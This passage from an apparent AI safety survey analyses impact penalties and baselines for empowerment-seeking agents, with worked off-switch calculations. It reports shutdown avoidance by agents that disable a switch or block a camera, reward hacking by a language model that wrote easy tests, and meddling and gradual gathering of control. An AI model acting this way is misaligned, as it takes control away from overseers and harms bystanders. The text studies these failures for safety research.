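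In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but training with MONA prevented this. Another experiment resembled the shutdown problem. An agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with a box so that it could deliver more boxes. The agent trained with MONA delivered one box, as intended.

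These agents pursued task rewards, so the results do not directly show how MONA would affect an empowerment maximizer. MONA should stop an agent with a two-step score from learning to walk to a door five steps away, unless the overseer approved of each step. It should also remove the agent's reason to disable a switch that nobody could press for another 20 steps.

Myopic training would do less to prevent near-term harm, because an empowerment reward depends on the agent's future options even when the agent maximizes only its immediate reward. The stronger pendulum already chose each action for its immediate effect on its empowerment score, as myopic training would require. To remove its incentive to hold the other pendulum down, a designer would also have to shorten the empowerment horizon or change what the score measures.

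In Ji and colleagues' skill-based method, a designer could set the discount factor to zero for the policy that seeks empowered states, but the skills its reward depends on would still have been trained to affect the distant future. Limiting both horizons would mean retraining those skills with a shorter horizon.

The overseer's approval may be more useful than the short planning horizon for limiting this behaviour. An overseer could reject an action that blocks a bystander's way out, even if the action immediately raises the user's empowerment. This works only if the overseer notices the harm and the approval is large enough to outweigh the empowerment gained. If a designer replaced the overseer with an automatic estimate of long-term empowerment, the agent would again have a reason to walk to the door and disable the distant switch.

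## Whether impact penalties limit the behaviour

An overseer can reject only the harmful actions it notices, so some researchers have looked for a more general restraint. An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when it makes large changes to the world, or to its own abilities, compared with a baseline state. A designer might hope to use such a penalty to give an agent a goal without also giving it a reason to gather control.

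### Penalizing influence

The most direct approach is to subtract empowerment from the reward. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to keep agents out of positions from which they could easily do damage. In their example, people might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

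They also explained why the idea would not work as written. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much its choices matter. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. An observer who writes down everything the agent does gives it maximum empowerment, although the notes may affect nobody. On the earlier grid, a sensor that registered such notes would distinguish all 25 two-step sequences, and the agent would have 4.64 bits instead of 3.70.

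A penalty on empowerment can even encourage damage. While a vase is intact, the agent can choose whether to break it, and that choice counts as one bit of empowerment. Once the vase is broken, the agent no longer has the choice and is no longer penalized for it. Amodei and colleagues therefore warned that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that empowerment can jump when the designer changes the horizon, which is an arbitrary choice. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests penalizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. The best-developed penalties compare which states the agent can reach, or which goals it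 can achieve, instead of measuring empowerment in bits.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get there, the reachability is zero. The penalty compares the current state s with the baseline state b:

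d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summing over all states y

Here |S| is the number of states in the world. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula takes the larger of the difference and zero, d counts only lost access, not new access.

For example, suppose there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and that travel time does not matter (γᵣ is 1). The penalty is 0.01β for an action that puts one state permanently out of reach and 0.40β for one that puts 40 out of reach. Earlier methods penalized an agent only for being unable to return to its starting state, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

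Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with the older penalty in a test where a box blocked the agent's way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay permanently, and a slightly longer route pushed it to one side. Neither route let the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. The agent took the shortest route under the older penalty and the longer one under relative reachability.

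A penalty on *lost* empowerment would similarly miss some side effects. If an action removes one reachable state and adds another, empowerment stays the same. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which is then destroyed. The agent's empowerment might not change, but the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, and relative reachability measures that loss.

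### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli extended the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, called auxiliary rewards, and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)], summing over the auxiliary rewards i

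R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took the given action and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. Picking up a key would raise this to 15, and breaking a tool would lower it to 5. Both actions incur a penalty of 0.5λ, because the formula uses only the size of the change. The penalty therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from losing it.

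The researchers chose the auxiliary rewards at random. They reasoned that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer meant to specify. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. In one of their gridworlds, five random rewards were enough.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent's task was to create or remove cells of certain colours. Its task reward ignored the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them. They compared it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

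| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers got these results with a single auxiliary reward. It came from a neural network they had trained to compress random observations into one number, so it contained no information about green cells. The gains in task reward surprised them, and they suggested that the penalty might also have helped the agent learn. When they made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

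SafeLife is good evidence that a penalty can reduce accidental damage with little loss of task performance. It is weaker evidence about power-seeking, because the agent had no rivals, no operator and no reward for control.

### What the agent is compared with

Depending on the baseline, the same penalty can restrain an agent or give it an incentive to interfere. An obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized for any distance from that state would resist every change, including changes made by other people.

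Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in an environment where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who would eat it at the end. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because some states would have become permanently unreachable once the person ate it.

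The researchers call this behaviour interference, but this section calls it meddling because earlier sections used "interference" for the noise that other agents add to an agent's control. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define the incentive to meddle by setting the task reward to zero, which leaves only the extra reward or penalty. The agent has the incentive if some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

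In almost every situation, a pure empowerment maximizer has an incentive to meddle, because doing nothing is rarely the best way to gain or keep options. Krakovna and colleagues note that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but encourage meddling, and they could not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this problem.

One remedy is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Without the agent, the person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent is not penalized for letting that happen. But this inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The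 vase would have broken without the agent, so each further step with the vase intact counted as an impact.

Turner and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Designers who use this baseline also have to simulate what would happen next, because a vase dropped from a tall building breaks only after the step in which the agent drops it.

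A stepwise baseline can also remove a good reason to undo an action. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If the baseline had been inaction from the start, the agent would have had a reason to close the door.

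Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a baseline of inaction from the start, combined with a task reward that continues for as long as the result lasts. An agent rewarded at every step the vase is intact would not put it back on the belt. Empowerment rewards already have this form. An assistant rewarded at every step for its user's empowerment would lose reward if it boxed the user in again after freeing them.

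Their own method rewards an agent for being able to reach randomly chosen future goals, but only those it could also have reached by following the baseline policy. They prove that, in deterministic worlds, this removes the incentive to meddle. An agent using exact calculations took the sushi in every episode without the baseline. Adding the baseline stopped this, and the agent caused no side effects in the other tests small enough for exact calculation. When a neural network estimated the future rewards, the baseline reduced meddling from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, but the agent still caused some side effects.

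The proof does not extend to worlds with random events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the visitor alone in that one case and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine, so it would have to know which case it was in. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. A robot that stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so a stepwise penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing, would ignore coffee the driver spilled on the seats.

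### Tests with an off switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli also built a gridworld in which the agent would shut down after two steps unless it disabled a switch. It could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result was for the agent to leave the task unfinished. Krakovna and colleagues used the same gridworld to compare a wider range of penalties.

| What the penalty counts | Baseline | Result in Turner and colleagues | Result in Krakovna and colleagues |
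|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses in attainable utility | Starting state | Disabled the switch | Left it alone |
| Gains and losses in attainable utility | Inaction from the start | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| Gains and losses in attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Left it alone | Not tested |
| Losses in attainable utility | Inaction from the start | Not tested | Disabled the switch |
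| Losses in attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Disabled the switch | Not tested |
| Losses in reachability | Inaction from the start | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |

The penalties that counted only losses failed because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as a gain. Turner and colleagues therefore penalized both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this also discourages the agent from making changes that people want.

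The two papers disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to how the penalty handled delayed effects. In both papers, shutdown ended the episode, so the agent received no further penalty once it was off. Krakovna and colleagues report that their results with the inaction baseline did not hold in another test, in which an interrupted agent was stuck in place. Conclusions about shutdown can therefore depend on whether the designer models it as the end of the episode or as an off state.

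A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model of the world also failed to handle delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996. Staying on forever then has a value of 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting appears to reduce this value by only 1. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1 before scaling, instead of 250. The successful agents avoided this error by simulating several consecutive steps of inaction.

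The learning agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1, but it also would not finish ordinary tasks. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was λ and the agent's reward for success was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### When the reward is itself empowerment

All of these experiments combined a penalty with a separate task. A simple calculation illustrates what would change if the reward were empowerment. Let E be the agent's empowerment in a state and E_b its empowerment in the baseline state, and suppose the agent's score is

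E − λ|E − E_b|

When E is above E_b, this equals (1 − λ)E + λE_b. When E is below E_b, it equals (1 + λ)E − λE_b. For a fixed baseline, the effect depends on whether λ is above or below 1:

- If λ is below 1, the score still rises with E everywhere. The ranking of states stays the same, so a greedy agent behaves as if there were no penalty.
- If λ is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent among all states at or above the baseline.
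- If λ is above 1, the score is highest at the baseline and falls on both sides of it.

A moderate impact penalty can limit an agent that has an ordinary task. A delivery robot might accept the penalty for taking a key that it needs and leave the other keys alone. An empowerment maximizer has no task that would justify taking one key but not another. If the penalty is below a certain threshold, the agent tries to take every key. Above that threshold, it does best by having exactly as much control as it would have had anyway, which would make it harmless in this respect but leave it with nothing useful to do.

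The agent on open floor has 3.70 bits of empowerment, so if the baseline is the starting state, E_b is also 3.70. With λ at 1.5, staying on scores 3.70 and being switched off scores 0 − 1.5 × 3.70, or −5.55. The penalty widens the gap between the two from 3.70 to 9.25, so the agent has a stronger reason to resist being switched off.

If the baseline is inaction, and an agent that did nothing would be switched off, E_b is zero. Allowing the shutdown then scores 0 and disabling the switch scores 3.70 − 1.5 × 3.70 = −1.85, so the agent allows the shutdown. Similarly, if inaction would leave the agent confined to the closed room with 2.00 bits, staying outside scores 1.15 and going in scores 2.00, so the agent goes in.

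The agent would not shut itself down early either, as long as the baseline follows the same schedule. An inactive agent would stay on until the operator's planned shutdown, so switching off before then would score −5.55. The agent therefore differs from the design that Gunter and colleagues mention, which shuts down immediately and does no useful work.

One-sided penalties give different results. With λ still at 1.5, the scores are:

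| What the penalty counts | Baseline | Switched off | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no penalty) | None | 0 | 3.70 |
| Gains and losses | Starting state | −5.55 | 3.70 |
| Gains and losses | Inaction leads to shutdown | 0 | −1.85 |
| Losses only | Starting state | −5.55 | 3.70 |
| Losses only | Inaction leads to shutdown | 0 | 3.70 |
| Gains only | Starting state | 0 | 3.70 |
| Gains only | Inaction leads to shutdown | 0 | −1.85 |

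A penalty on gains alone never makes resisting shutdown more attractive than no penalty would, and with the right baseline it works as well as a penalty on both gains and losses. But it would leave the agent free to destroy its own options, including by breaking things that people value, so a designer would need another way to prevent that damage. A penalty on losses alone gives the agent no reason to accept shutdown under either baseline, which is consistent with the experiments that used an inaction baseline.

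### What happens after the first act

The −1.85 penalty in these calculations applies at every step if the baseline is inaction from the start. A stepwise baseline resets at each step, so once the agent has disabled the switch, doing nothing would leave the agent on. E_b then becomes 3.70 and the penalty disappears.

Suppose the agent adds up its scores with a discount factor of 0.9. If it disables the switch, it scores −1.85 at the first step and 3.70 at every later step, for a discounted total of about 31.5. If it allows the shutdown, its total is 0. The penalty still makes a greedy agent accept shutdown, but a far-sighted agent disables the switch because the later scores outweigh the one-time penalty. To change the far-sighted agent's choice, λ would have to be above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here and 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

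The same weakness lets an agent accumulate control gradually. When the agent picks up a key that permanently adds one bit, it receives a penalty of 1.5 but gains 10 over time. The baseline then includes the key, so the agent can go on to the next one.

The designer can fix this by comparing totals instead of single states, as attainable utility preservation does with its Q values. The total empowerment from staying on is 37.0 bits, and the total after a shutdown is zero. The one-time penalty is then 1.5 × 37.0 = 55.5, so disabling the switch is worth 37.0 − 55.5 = −18.5, equivalent to losing 1.85 at every step. The fix works only if the agent's model correctly predicts that inaction would lead to shutdown, a prediction the learning agent in the off-switch test got wrong.

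### Whose options the penalty protects

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an impact penalty can fail to protect other people, because an agent can keep all of its options while someone else loses theirs. Relative reachability measures which states the agent can reach, and attainable utility preservation measures which goals it can pursue. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options.

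A penalty on lost reachability can be zero even when an assistant takes away a person's control. Suppose a lamp has two switches, one for the person and one for the assistant. The person can turn the lamp on or off as long as the assistant leaves its own switch alone. The assistant then starts watching the person's switch and flipping its own whenever needed to keep the lamp on. The person's empowerment falls from one bit to none, but the penalty is zero because the assistant can still turn the lamp off and so can reach every state it could reach before.

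Yang and colleagues raise this objection to both methods. A room or resource may remain accessible in principle while its use depends entirely on what the assistant does. Their measure of bystander disempowerment is meant to detect this, because it tracks how the bystander's own actions affect what happens next.

A designer could turn that measure into a penalty. In the earlier example, the assistant can push a box into a hallway, giving its user four bits and the bystander one, or move aside, giving the user three and leaving the bystander with two. Suppose its score is the user's bits minus β for each bit the bystander loses relative to having no assistant. Pushing the box scores 4 − β and moving aside scores 3, so the assistant moves aside if β is above 1. Unlike the sum of both people's scores that Yang and colleagues tested, this score penalizes harming the bystander but gives no extra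 reward for serving them.

A penalty that counts bits of empowerment can still protect options that are useless to the person who has them. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' seven-switch example, a person has high empowerment but cannot achieve any of their goals. An assistant could therefore block a bystander's way out and avoid the penalty by providing a panel of useless switches. For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often it would happen by chance. Designers could estimate both rates from records of past interactions.

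Other recent work penalizes harm directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the reward for each action, measuring harm against a reference action. A treatment with good average results can therefore score lower than a milder one if it leaves too many patients worse off. The mother-child paper goes further and makes harm to the person in the agent's care a constraint. The agent rules out unacceptable actions before choosing among the rest, so no amount of reward can make up for unacceptable harm. Both approaches require a definition of harm, which the designers of general impact penalties had hoped to avoid.

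### Penalties in newer safety designs

Language-model agents can also cause damage nobody asked for, for example by misusing their tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied this problem by testing finished agents rather than by changing their training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty from attainable utility preservation to such agents. Their version penalizes changes in the scores that a group of overseers give the agent's actions, instead of changes in the agent's own abilities.

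Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an impact penalty a more modest role. The design has five separate goals, and each carries enough weight to outrank those below it:

1. Defer to a person before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects, using a form of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot see the whole world.
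5. Do the task.

Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals waits for permission and preserves the switch in a simple one-round game, and extends a weaker guarantee to longer interactions. The switch has its own term, so protecting it does not depend on the general penalty, which ranks fourth. Nayebi also proves that no single ordinary reward can produce every standard feature of a correctable agent in all environments, if the environments can include an off action, a way for the agent to raise its own reward, and disasters that the reward counts as good.

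The guarantee requires a limit, B, on the size of the task reward. The weight on truthfulness must exceed B times the weight on the task plus half the weight on avoiding large effects. The weight on deference must exceed that sum plus the weight on truthfulness. A higher limit therefore requires higher weights on the safety goals. If the task were to maximize empowerment, a limit of 3.70 would be enough for the two-step agent on open floor, but an agent that could reach 1,024 outcomes would need a limit of 10. The designer would have to cap the empowerment reward in advance or raise the other weights as the agent found more to control.
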